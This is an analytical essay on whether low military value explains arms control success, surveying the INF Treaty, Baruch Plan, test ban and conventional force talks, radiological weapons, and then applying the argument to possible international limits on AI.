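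In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and older missiles of the same kind. Moscow would have given up hundreds of working missiles in exchange for the United States not deploying new ones. The American officials who drafted this "zero option" mostly expected Moscow to refuse, and it did. In July 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, sketched a compromise during a walk in the Swiss woods. Each side would have kept 75 launchers in Europe, and the United States would not have deployed the Pershing II. Both governments turned it down. The first Pershing IIs reached West Germany in November 1983, and the Soviet delegates walked out of the talks.

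In January 1986, ten months after coming to power, Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century, starting with cuts that included the medium-range missiles in Europe. The plan came from the General Staff, under Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev. One Soviet general later claimed that Akhromeyev saw little risk in it, because even if the Americans accepted, the Soviet Union could make full use of its advantage in conventional forces.

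Gorbachev and Reagan met at Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles in Europe and stopped insisting that British and French missiles count on the Western side. But he tied the offer to limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence programme, and Reagan refused those limits.

In February 1987 the Politburo dropped the link. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev had urged him to do this in a long memorandum that was mostly about American politics. The Iran–Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, and a quick deal on medium-range missiles seemed the only way to get a treaty on long-range ones before he left office. Yakovlev thought the concessions would not harm Soviet security, but he did not argue that the SS-20 had lost its military value.

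Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, went to Moscow in April and asked for the treaty to cover shorter-range missiles too. The United States had none deployed, and Shultz insisted on the right to match the Soviet ones. Gorbachev preferred to scrap them all. The West German government at first resisted, because the nuclear weapons left in Europe would have such short ranges that they threatened Germany most. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why NATO Needs a Conventional Defense* reported that the government felt "uniquely exposed". In August Chancellor Helmut Kohl agreed to give up West Germany's Pershing IA missiles as well, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December.

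### Terms and inspections

The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, had wanted to keep some conventional ones, but Reagan overruled him, according to the National Security Archive (2019). Missiles of the same range on ships, submarines and aircraft remained legal. Each side had to remove the nuclear warheads before destroying the missiles, but didn't have to dismantle the warheads.

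Each side gave the other a list of the sites where it had missiles, 133 for the Soviet Union and 34 for the United States. Inspectors then checked the numbers and watched the destruction, which took three years. They could also visit declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year by the time inspections ended.

In March 1987 the Soviet Union endorsed inspections anywhere and at any time, which Savranskaya and Blanton say went well beyond what Washington was willing to accept. The final rules were narrower and let each side permanently station inspectors outside one of the other's factories. The Americans went to Votkinsk, west of the Urals, and the Soviets to Magna, Utah. Votkinsk had made the SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, a legal long-range missile with a very similar first stage. The Americans measured what left the factory and could scan some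 of the containers, but they did not see the production lines. These limits reduced the disclosure problem. The total ban also helped, because a single SS-20 anywhere was a violation.

The inspections ended on 31 May 2001 (State Department, *Fact Sheet*, 2001), 13 years after the treaty took effect. The ban had no end date, but from then on each side had to rely on its own satellites and spies to check compliance.

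### How each side valued them

Soviet leaders feared that the Pershing II could destroy their government before anyone in Moscow had time to react, and Gorbachev called it "a gun pressed to our temple". He told The Moscow Times (2012) that deploying Soviet medium-range missiles had been a mistake, because it let the United States put Pershing IIs within five minutes of Moscow. But by American experts' figures, the missile could not quite reach Moscow, which was about 2,000 km from the bases in West Germany.

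In the inequality R > V + qH, however, this fear is much stronger evidence about R (what Moscow gained from American restraint) than about V (what Moscow lost by scrapping its own missiles).

The best evidence that the treaty deprived NATO of something useful comes from General Bernard Rogers, NATO's military commander until June 1987. In an interview for The Christian Science Monitor's *Maintaining credible deterrence in Europe*, published that April, he described the drawbacks of the alternatives to the missiles. He said aircraft would suffer heavy losses against Soviet air defences and were also needed to fight Soviet tanks. The F-111 bomber could reach only the three western military districts of the Soviet Union, even with refuelling. Cruise missiles on ships might not be available when NATO wanted them. Submarine missiles could reach the targets, but Soviet commanders would not be able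 to tell a limited strike for NATO from the start of an all-out American attack, and might launch everything they had.

Rogers had already criticised the zero proposal, and the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported in February that Reagan had told him to step down. After he retired, he urged the Senate to reject the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Chief Endorses INF Treaty* reported that his successor, General John Galvin, told senators he could still deter an attack without the missiles and that the treaty's risks were avoidable. Neither man was neutral, since Rogers wanted to keep a weapon he had spent years getting into Europe and Galvin was serving under a president who wanted the treaty ratified.

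After the treaty, NATO's commanders asked for a new version of Lance, a short-range nuclear missile. The New York Review of Books pointed out that it would have almost the same range as the missiles NATO had just agreed to give up. The commanders evidently thought the treaty had left a gap. Their governments were less convinced, since they put off the decision in 1989 and Washington cancelled the missile in 1990, after the Berlin Wall had fallen.

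The Soviet armed forces accepted the loss of the SS-20 because the treaty also removed the Pershing II, but many officers fought to keep the Oka. The army was proud of this new, highly mobile missile, whose tested range of 400 km put it outside the treaty's limits. While Akhromeyev was out of the room, Gorbachev and Shevardnadze offered to give it up in a meeting with Shultz. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". In late May a young West German landed a small plane next to Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov. Officers who kept raising the subject of the Oka faced party discipline.

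The Americans had some reason to be suspicious of the Oka. Papers for a Soviet meeting in October 1987 put the range of a modified version at up to 600 km, and their drafters advised against telling Washington.

### Whether other weapons could do the same work

Supporters of the low-value thesis can reply that both sides could hit the same targets with many other weapons. The Soviet Union could aim long-range missiles at Europe, and the United States had aircraft, cruise missiles at sea and some 400 submarine missiles that it could use in NATO's defence. The deployed missiles that the treaty removed also carried only about 2% of the more than 20,000 nuclear warheads the United States had in 1987, and 4% of the Soviet Union's roughly 40,000. Even in Europe, NATO would keep 4,600 nuclear weapons, according to Stars and Stripes' *Rogers wants tactical nuke upgrade* (1987).

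The percentages don't settle much, because the Pershing II wasn't feared for its numbers. The argument about substitutes is better, and it is a legitimate defense of the thesis because a missile's military value depends partly on whether other weapons can replace it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the SS-20 was worth 20 to Moscow and other missiles could provide 90% of that value. Moscow would lose only 2 by giving it up. If the Oka was worth 5 and other missiles could provide 40% of that value, Moscow would lose 3 by giving it up, more than it would lose with the SS-20, even though the Oka was the less powerful missile.

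But substitutes count only if they existed at the time and the people making the decision thought they were good enough.

The SS-20 passes this test. Long-range missiles could destroy the same cities and bases, and the General Staff had already stopped believing it could win a nuclear war in Europe. The American missiles are a mixed case. Other weapons could destroy most of their targets, though not as quickly as the Pershing II. Rogers also thought the missiles gave NATO a step between battlefield weapons and all-out war. I find this hard to reconcile with Soviet leaders' belief that the Pershing II was meant to kill them in the first five minutes. They were unlikely to see its use as a limited step.

 

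Of the missiles the treaty removed, the Oka is the weakest example of low military value. The Soviet army still had more than 1,200 shorter-range missiles in Europe by Rogers's count, but none could fly farther than about 300 km, and most were older than the Oka. Soviet officers clearly did not think the older missiles were good enough.

So the treaty removed weapons that were neither marginal nor central. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls them key to both countries' security strategies, which seems too strong, since each side's deterrent rested chiefly on its long-range forces. The treaty is therefore not a clear counterexample to the necessity version of the thesis, but it does count against the claim that rivals give up only what their armed forces can easily spare. A defender of the thesis would have to judge the Oka's value by Gorbachev's opinion rather than the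 army's. That may be right, because he made the decision, but his opinion depended more on how likely he thought a war was than on the missile itself.

### Why Moscow agreed in 1987

The Soviet delegates walked out of the talks in 1983, and in 1987 Gorbachev accepted more than Reagan had first asked for. The missiles' military value can't easily explain that change, because the two sides had much the same missiles, and much the same substitutes for them, in both years.

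Gorbachev's policy explains the treaty much better. He stopped making a deal conditional on limits to missile defence, gave up the Oka missile over his generals' objections and let in inspectors. Doubts that predated his government helped him. The General Staff had questioned the use of nuclear weapons in Europe for more than a decade, but under Brezhnev and his two successors those doubts had not spread beyond the planners.

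Economic strain probably influenced Gorbachev's general direction more than it influenced this treaty. His aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in January 1986 that the country had to free itself from the burden of the arms race to revive. The Center for History and New Media likewise links Gorbachev's 1988 cuts in the armed forces to the weak Soviet economy. But the Soviet Union had already paid for the SS-20s and Okas, and destroying them cost more money, so the big savings would have to come from later agreements.

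The Western deployment gave Moscow something to bargain for. Gorbachev's own account supports this, since he regretted the SS-20 for bringing the Pershing II to Europe. He would have had little apparent reason to scrap the SS-20s on these terms if NATO had deployed nothing. Yet the Soviets first responded to the deployment by walking out of the talks. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Reagan's belligerence had backfired by making Soviet leaders less willing to compromise. The missiles may have been necessary for the deal, but there was no deal until Moscow had a leader who wanted one.

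Public protest had a less direct effect. In October 1983 hundreds of thousands of people marched in Bonn, London and other cities, but the missiles arrived anyway. Geiger writes in *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option* that Kohl counted going ahead with deployment despite the protests among his greatest political successes. But protest had made the zero option attractive to Western governments in 1981, and because they had proposed it publicly, they could hardly reject it when Moscow accepted. Soviet leaders also watched European opinion. Yakovlev and Shevardnadze argued that a new offer would make up for the bad impression left by the Soviet return to nuclear testing in February 1987.

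### How the treaty ended

Both sides kept the treaty through the 1990s. In 2007 Putin complained that other countries near Russia were building medium-range missiles while Russia and the United States could not. By American accounts, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, at about the same time. The treaty allowed tests from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. American officials said that Russia flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each test looked legal, they said, but together the tests allowed Russia to develop a long-range mobile missile. Washington made the accusation public in 2014. Russia denied it and gave the range as 480 km.

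The 9M729 is a problem for the argument that a weapon is marginal if it has substitutes. Russia was also developing cruise missiles of similar range for ships and aircraft, and in 2015 its ships in the Caspian Sea fired some at Syria, about 1,500 km away. By that argument the 9M729 was marginal too, yet Russia risked a major treaty to get it. A truck is cheaper than a ship and easier to hide, which may have been reason enough. But the SS-20 had similar advantages, so substitutes alone can't explain why Moscow gave up the SS-20 and built the 9M729.

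American interest in such missiles had also grown, mainly because of China. China had never joined the treaty, and in 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that more than 90% of China's land-based missiles would have violated it. Many of them carried conventional warheads and were accurate enough to hit air bases. Weinberger's conventional missiles, which Reagan had given up fairly easily, now looked much more useful. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019, citing the 9M729, and tested a ground-launched Tomahawk cruise missile 16 days later.

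Putin then promised not to deploy medium-range missiles in any region where the United States had none. NATO rejected the offer because Russia had already fielded the 9M729. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) reports that Russia had four battalions of the missile by 2019 and may have added a fifth since. In 2020 Putin also suggested that the two sides inspect each other's sites in Kaliningrad, Poland and Romania. The United States showed some interest in new limits in early 2022 but broke off the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine. On 4 August 2025 Russia dropped its moratorium, citing American deployments in the Philippines and Australia of the Typhon, a ground launcher for Tomahawk missiles.

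By then Russia had a new ballistic missile in this class, the Oreshnik, which it first fired at Ukraine in November 2024. Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, puts its range at about 3,500 km with up to six nuclear warheads, and describes it as probably the first two stages of a long-range missile with a different payload. He and his colleagues identified a likely base in Belarus, five kilometres from the Russian border. In September 2026 Ukraine's intelligence chief said units of a brigade equipped with the Oreshnik were in Belarus (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*).

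The United States had planned to send a Typhon battalion to Germany, but President Trump decided in May 2026 to reduce American forces there, which seemed to end the plan. ntv's *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026) relayed a report that the Pentagon was worried about provoking Russia. In July Germany agreed to buy its own Tomahawks and Typhon launchers. hartpunkt's *Europäische Deep-Strike-Fähigkeiten und die Frage der nuklearen Eskalation* (2026) notes that French officials have since said they worry such weapons could escalate a war with Russia.

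Chancellor Friedrich Merz said the purchase would close "a critical strategic gap", according to Defense News' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026). Germany already has the Taurus, a cruise missile with a range of about 500 km, but aircraft must carry it within reach of its targets. In 1987, Rogers made much the same complaint about relying on aircraft.

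## Whether military value explains the failed negotiations

If the low-value thesis is right, talks on central weapons should have broken down because at least one government thought it couldn't do without the weapon. But governments also distrusted each other, argued over inspectors and faced opponents at home, and any of these could have ended the talks. A failure is good evidence for the thesis only if the parties would probably have refused a deal even without these other obstacles.

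### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. President Truman's negotiator, Bernard Baruch, told a new United Nations commission the terms on which the country would give them up. An international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mining onwards, and only that authority could do research on atomic explosives. The United States would dispose of its bombs once this system was working.

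Most of the Baruch Plan came from a report that American officials and scientists had finished in March. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, says Baruch's one major change was to add penalties. The report had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted violators to face "immediate and certain" punishment that no country could veto in the Security Council.

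Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a rival plan. It would have banned making or using atomic weapons and given their owners three months to destroy them. Moscow also insisted on keeping its veto. The two plans put the steps in opposite orders. Baruch's would have had the Soviet Union open its mines and stop its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have had the United States destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

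The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where he would have had a veto. A scientific adviser had just warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification, so Stalin may only have wanted a better argument. He had already launched a crash programme, in August 1945, to build a bomb. In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not get past the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

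Forty years later, in a passage the Wilson Center quotes, Gromyko said he had no doubt that Stalin would have insisted on building a Soviet bomb. He added that Stalin knew Truman would keep the American bombs. His account therefore points to distrust as well as military value. If Stalin had believed that Truman would disarm, a ban could have benefited him greatly, since it would have ended the American monopoly and left him with the largest army in Europe.

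A staged plan, in which the United States handed over bombs as inspectors gained access, would have made it less of a problem to decide whether disarmament or inspection came first. But American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb, which Soviet scientists had not yet learned. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021) also finds that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up whatever hope it had for international control. The paper calls the failure "overdetermined", given the two countries' conflicting interests and growing mistrust. The failure of the Baruch Plan is therefore consistent with the low-value thesis, but the plan would probably have failed even if the thesis were false.

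### Three inspections or seven

The record on nuclear testing is more useful because the negotiators came much closer to agreement. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect most nuclear explosions, including 90% of underground ones down to five kilotons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn and began to negotiate a permanent ban.

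The test ban talks stalled over underground tests, which can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. Washington wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces Washington's early figure of 20 visits a year to a plan to sample 20% of the unidentified seismic events in the Soviet Union. Moscow would usually accept only three. By the spring of 1960 the two sides had agreed on the outline of a treaty that left out small underground tests, but not on the number of inspections. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit that might have settled the number collapsed.

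The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and soon withdrew its offer of inspections. In December 1962 Khrushchev again offered two or three inspections, believing that Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, had suggested two to four. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. The two conversations had taken place without an interpreter. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the United States lowered its demand to seven in February 1963. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

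A rough calculation shows how much the gap between three and seven inspections mattered. The original American plan implies about 100 unidentified events a year. If 10 of these were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test, three inspections would have had a 27% chance of catching at least one test and seven would have had a 53% chance. If there were only one secret test, the chances would have been 3% and 7%. Real inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious sites, but no number of inspections clearly separated a safe treaty from an unsafe one. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes both three and seven as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

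Khrushchev objected mostly to having inspectors at all. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He also thought, with some reason, that they would be spies. Eisenhower had hoped that inspections would open Soviet society to "qualified observers". When negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev ruled out even one inspection. Kimball and Boese report in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that he compared American assurances to a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon.

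The negotiators then took ten days to agree on a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water. Each side could detect those tests with its own equipment, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out, so neither had to admit inspectors. This looks like strong evidence that verification mattered more than military value.

But the treaty also left out the tests that the armed forces most needed. Underground tests could serve most of the purposes of atmospheric ones, at greater expense, but had no substitute themselves. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs had argued that the United States could keep its superiority "only through an energetic test program in all environments". They accepted the treaty after Kennedy promised them a large underground programme and more money for the weapons laboratories. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that officials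 began preparing higher-yield underground tests in August, the month in which the three governments signed. Underground tests were both hard to detect and hard to replace, so we can't tell from the 1963 treaty which of the two mattered more.

Later talks help to separate military value from disputes over inspection as explanations. In negotiations from 1977 to 1980, Moscow accepted seismic stations on its territory and, in principle, voluntary inspections. The talks still produced no comprehensive test ban, so better inspection terms were clearly not enough. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980) shows that in March 1977 the Chiefs opposed a comprehensive ban partly because of its potential effect on military capabilities. Relations with Moscow were also getting worse, and the talks did not survive the Carter administration.

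Some civilian leaders disagreed with the Chiefs. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and McNamara, his defence secretary, thought the United States would run a greater risk without a test ban than with one. But even if Khrushchev had accepted six inspections, the Chiefs' opposition might have defeated the treaty in the Senate. People who could block an agreement valued the weapons highly, and a president who valued the weapons less could not simply overrule those people.

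### Tanks in Europe

The talks on conventional forces make a cleaner comparison, because the failure and the later success concerned the same kinds of forces. NATO and the Warsaw Pact opened talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) in Vienna in October 1973. NATO wanted each bloc to keep no more than 700,000 ground troops in Central Europe. The Warsaw Pact had more troops there and would have had to withdraw far more, so it proposed similar cuts on both sides instead. It accepted equal ceilings in principle in 1978, but said it had only about 805,000 ground troops in the area. NATO counted roughly 150,000 more, and the two sides never settled the difference. Pugwash (1982), an organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament, already listed the Vienna talks among the long negotiations that had met a "negative fate".

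The troops were central to Soviet plans for a war in Europe. They also kept communist governments in power, as they had in Czechoslovakia in 1968. This political role isn't military value in the thesis's sense, but it made the troops just as hard to give up. The United States also didn't need an agreement. It had wanted the talks partly to stop the Senate from bringing American troops home unilaterally, and the talks did that as long as they continued.

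In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks without waiting for a treaty. The MBFR talks closed two months later, and negotiations on the CFE Treaty opened in March 1989. By May the Warsaw Pact had proposed a ceiling of 20,000 tanks for each bloc, the limit the treaty adopted in November 1990. NATO put the Pact's total at about 51,500, so the Pact was offering to give up more than half its tanks.

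This offer came six months before the Berlin Wall fell, so the collapse of the Warsaw Pact can't explain why Moscow conceded the main point. The collapse did make the rest much easier. In early 1990 Moscow agreed to withdraw its troops from Czechoslovakia and Hungary, whose new governments wanted them gone, so many of the Soviet tanks in Eastern Europe had to leave with or without a treaty.

Inspection had also become easier. In 1986 the Soviet Union had agreed to let foreign inspectors observe military exercises on its territory, and both sides had since found under the INF Treaty that they could tolerate much more inspection. But verification had not been the only problem in Vienna. Even if inspectors had counted the disputed troops, Moscow would still have had to decide to withdraw them.

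The tanks were no less capable in 1990 than in 1980, but Gorbachev expected to need them less because he thought a war with NATO was unlikely and was unwilling to use force to hold Eastern Europe. His generals seem to have disagreed. Before the treaty was signed, the army moved thousands of tanks east of the Urals, outside the area that the limits covered. A supporter of the low-value thesis can fairly say that the tanks had lost much of their value to Gorbachev, who made the decision. But this happened because Soviet policy had changed, which nobody could have predicted by studying the tanks.

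### A ban on weapons that almost nobody wanted

If low military value were enough for agreement, radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, should have been easy to ban. *It's time to prohibit radiological weapons*, an article by Bidgood, Meyer and Potter for the European Leadership Network, reports that the United States and the Soviet Union both tested such weapons after the Second World War and gave them up by the late 1950s. In 1970 a disarmament conference in Geneva endorsed a Dutch paper expressing doubt that they had much practical significance. An army that used them would contaminate ground it wanted to cross, and enemy soldiers would fall ill too slowly to prevent retaliation.

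In 1975 the Soviet Union called for a treaty against all new weapons of mass destruction without specifying what they were. American officials feared that this could cover "virtually anything (including the jaw-bone of an ass)", according to War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, so they proposed a treaty on radiological weapons instead. The two governments negotiated for two years and presented a joint draft in July 1979.

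The Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Fortieth Meeting* (1979) shows that the draft treaty on radiological weapons required little of states. It banned devices and materials specifically designed to cause harm through radioactive decay, and explicitly excluded nuclear weapons. States could take complaints to a committee of experts or to the Security Council. The American delegate hoped that the Committee, which had about 40 members, could finish the treaty in time for that autumn's UN General Assembly session.

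Instead, the members argued about the treaty until 1992. Some wanted it to include promises of nuclear disarmament. Sweden wanted it to ban attacks on nuclear facilities, because bombing a reactor could spread as much radiation as a weapon designed for the purpose. Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor in Iraq in June 1981 made the Swedish proposal seem more urgent. But the Netherlands, West Germany, France, Britain and other NATO members opposed it. Castelli (2025) explains in *Europe, Nuclear Risks, and the Politics of Restraint* that they did not want to restrict what their armed forces could attack.

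Negotiators tried handling the two subjects separately, then together, then separately again. Zaleski (2011), in *New Types and Systems of WMD*, reports that by 1992 the draft on radiological weapons was well advanced, but members still disagreed about its scope and how to define the weapons. The committee working on it never met again.

NATO governments valued the freedom to bomb nuclear sites, which the United States and Israel used against Iran in June 2025. A defender of the claim that low military value is enough for cooperation could therefore argue that the talks failed over something valuable. This is a fair point about Sweden's proposal, but it doesn't explain why the superpowers let the proposal stop them. They could have signed their own draft and invited others to join, as they had done with the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but they apparently didn't think it was worth the trouble.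 Kucharski, Bidgood and Warnke conclude in *Negotiating Draft Radiological Weapons Convention* that the draft and related efforts mostly served other goals "rather than representing priorities in and of themselves".

Low military value may even have made the treaty easier to block. In the inequality R > V + qH, both V and R were close to zero for radiological weapons. A government that held up the treaty to get something else had almost nothing to lose, and other governments had little reason to offer concessions to win its support.

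ENMOD also banned weapons that the superpowers hardly wanted, and governments signed it less than two years after Washington and Moscow presented identical drafts. One difference may be that the superpowers jointly chaired the Geneva conference where they negotiated ENMOD, a position they lost when the Committee on Disarmament replaced the conference in 1979.

As far as anyone knows, neither superpower ever deployed radiological weapons. Their low military value explains this restraint very well, but low value does not guarantee a treaty.

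### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the main Cold War cases by how much officials at the time valued what an agreement would take away.

| Prior value | What states were asked to give up | What officials believed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Military activity in Antarctica, 1959 | Neither side had known plans for weapons there | Agreed and kept |
| Low | Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Missiles did the job better | Agreed and kept |
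| Low | Handing nuclear weapons to other states, 1968 | Neither superpower much wanted to | Agreed and kept |
| Low | Warheads on the seabed, 1971 | Submarines already did the job | Agreed and kept |
| Low | New missile launchers, SALT I, 1972 | Washington was building none; Moscow could finish its own | Agreed and kept |
| Low | Biological weapons, 1972 | Washington saw little use for them; Moscow hoped for better ones | Agreed; Moscow cheated |
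| Low | Environmental warfare, 1977 | American rainmaking had achieved little | Agreed and kept |
| Low | Radiological weapons, 1979–92 | Both superpowers had abandoned them | No treaty |
| Middling | Tests in the air, in space and under water, 1963 | Underground tests could mostly replace them | Agreed and kept |
| Middling | Missile defences, 1972 | The Pentagon wanted them; Congress would pay for few | Kept for 30 years |
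| Middling | Medium-range missiles, 1987 | Useful, but other weapons could do much of the work | Kept for about 20 years |
| Middling | Chemical weapons, 1993 | A deterrent in the 1980s, but less necessary by 1991 | Agreed; both destroyed their declared stocks |
| Middling | Anti-satellite weapons, 1978–89 | More useful as armies came to rely on satellites | No treaty |
| High | Atomic bombs, 1946 | Stalin wanted his own; Truman would not disarm first | No treaty |
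| High | More bombers and missiles, 1964 | Moscow was behind and expected to catch up | No treaty |
| High | Underground tests, 1958–80 | The Joint Chiefs thought testing essential | No treaty |
| High | Multiple warheads, SALT I, 1972 | Washington planned to deploy thousands | No limit |
| High | Troops in Central Europe, 1973–89 | Moscow relied on them for war and for control | No treaty |
| High | Tanks and artillery in Europe, 1990 | Soviet generals valued them more than Gorbachev did | Kept until 2007 |
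| High | Soviet heavy missiles, START I, 1991 | Among the best Soviet weapons | Agreed and kept |

The superpowers reached agreements and kept them for at least a decade in six of the eight cases of low military value, four of the five of moderate value and two of the seven of high value. This fits the version of the thesis in which low military value makes cooperation more likely. But they were no more successful with low-value weapons than with moderate-value ones, perhaps because a state gains more when its rival gives up something useful.

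Several of the ratings are debatable. In the winter of 1961–62, Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought that national security depended on atmospheric tests, but Kennedy's science adviser did not. The cases also aren't independent, since the forces in Central Europe appear twice. If the CFE Treaty moved to the middling group because Gorbachev no longer thought the tanks essential, the only success among the six remaining high-value cases would be START I, which Gorbachev also signed.

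### The talks that never happened

The table also leaves out weapons that governments never seriously negotiated over, and this distorts the comparison in two ways.

Many marginal weapons never reach a negotiation because nobody cares enough to propose one. In 1977, the Soviet list of new weapons included radiological weapons and three others: particle beams, low-frequency sound and electromagnetic radiation. Zaleski describes the list shrinking as technical problems made people doubt that such weapons would work. None of the three others led to a treaty during the Cold War. If they counted as low-value failures, the success rate for low-value weapons would fall from six in eight to six in eleven. Other useless weapons never got onto a list, so the table probably makes low value look more helpful than it was.

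Governments also avoid talks on high-value weapons when they expect the talks to fail. In the 1980s, for example, the United States refused to negotiate limits on its navy, which it needed to get troops and supplies to Europe. If officials had dismissed seven such proposals before talks began, counting them as failures would lower the success rate for high-value weapons from two in seven to two in fourteen. Omitting these cases therefore makes the low-value thesis look weaker than it should. Nobody knows which of the two distortions is larger.

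Some of the talks were mostly for show. Kimball and Boese think the superpowers' arms control proposals in the early 1950s were mainly propaganda, and the National Security Archive says that American presidents sometimes sought a comprehensive test ban "only rhetorically". If a government makes an offer expecting its rival to refuse, the refusal is weak evidence of whether a serious offer would have worked.

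Lists of treaties, such as the 128 that Wan and colleagues studied, can't correct for any of this. Uppsala University's *Working group 1* describes a more promising database, still under construction, of more than 1,600 episodes in negotiations over nuclear weapons programmes. The database should make failed talks easier to count. To find talks that never began, historians would need to search government archives for proposals that officials considered and dropped, and record why.

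## The case that AI is too valuable for comparable agreements

The superpowers reached and kept limits in only two of the seven Cold War cases where officials highly valued what an agreement would take away. Pessimists about artificial intelligence (AI) think it belongs with those seven and would be even harder to limit. Nuclear weapons were central to war but mattered little to the economy, so a country that accepted fewer warheads gave up some military power and saved money. A country that held back on AI could lose both military power and income.

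Pessimists make three independent claims. The first is that AI is too useful to give up. The second is that a lead in AI might become permanent, so the leader would gain nothing from restraint. The third is that armies and companies use AI so widely that nobody could inspect it without exposing a lot of other information.

### What AI is worth

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump promised to secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary. He told the defence and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced commercial models without delay and to plan high-security computing centres for future systems.

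The American armed forces have adopted AI quickly. In September 2026 James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its portal to commercial AI models (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). About 500,000 of them seemed to use generative AI almost every day. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI. Graham (2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*) reports a higher official figure.

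But the number of users doesn't measure how much the armed forces would lose without AI. The Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil partly for back-office work. The Maven Smart System is closer to combat. It helps commanders combine intelligence and choose targets, and Harper reports that more than 100,000 personnel use it.

The war in Ukraine is better evidence of AI's military value. *The Tragedy of Productivity* cites an estimate that about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because the enemy jams the radio signal or the target is out of range. A drone that uses AI to steer itself over the last stretch doesn't need the signal there. In March 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry opened its battlefield data to partners who want to train AI models, and its minister said that "the future of warfare belongs to autonomous systems". But both armies also fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which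 nobody can jam, and these partly substitute for AI.

The economic stakes are easier to measure. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest $720–740 billion of capital in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a tally of the companies' own guidance. In the third quarter they spent 84% more than a year earlier. AI is the main reason for the increase, though some of the money goes on warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the president's request for that bill at about $1.07 trillion, so the four companies plan to invest about two-thirds as much. The bill covers most military spending apart from nuclear weapons programmes and construction.

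These investments show how much companies expect AI to earn, but those expectations could be wrong. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most about 0.55% over ten years. *The Tragedy of Productivity* notes that in October 2026 he acknowledged that AI agents had arrived faster than he expected, although he still thought companies were slow to use them in production.

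The American government says AI is very valuable, but its war plans and private papers would be better evidence of what it believes, and those will probably stay secret for decades. An agreement would also depend on what China believes, and China publishes less about its military AI.

### Eight dimensions

Ali Dasdan's *The Tragedy of Productivity* compares "transformative" AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions. By "transformative" he means systems near or above human-level general intelligence. His ratings are qualitative judgements rather than measurements.

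| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, mainly military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Military and economic motives | Mainly military, alongside a large civilian industry | Mainly military, alongside civilian power | Both push towards more AI |
| Separating civilian from military use | Partly possible | Partly possible; enrichment is partly observable | Impossible |
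| Verification | Inspections for chemical weapons, none for biological | Inspectors can track materials | Software is hard to observe; large-scale computing is partly observable |
| Cost to reputation | High | Mixed, since the bomb brings stigma and prestige | Low, since leading brings prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
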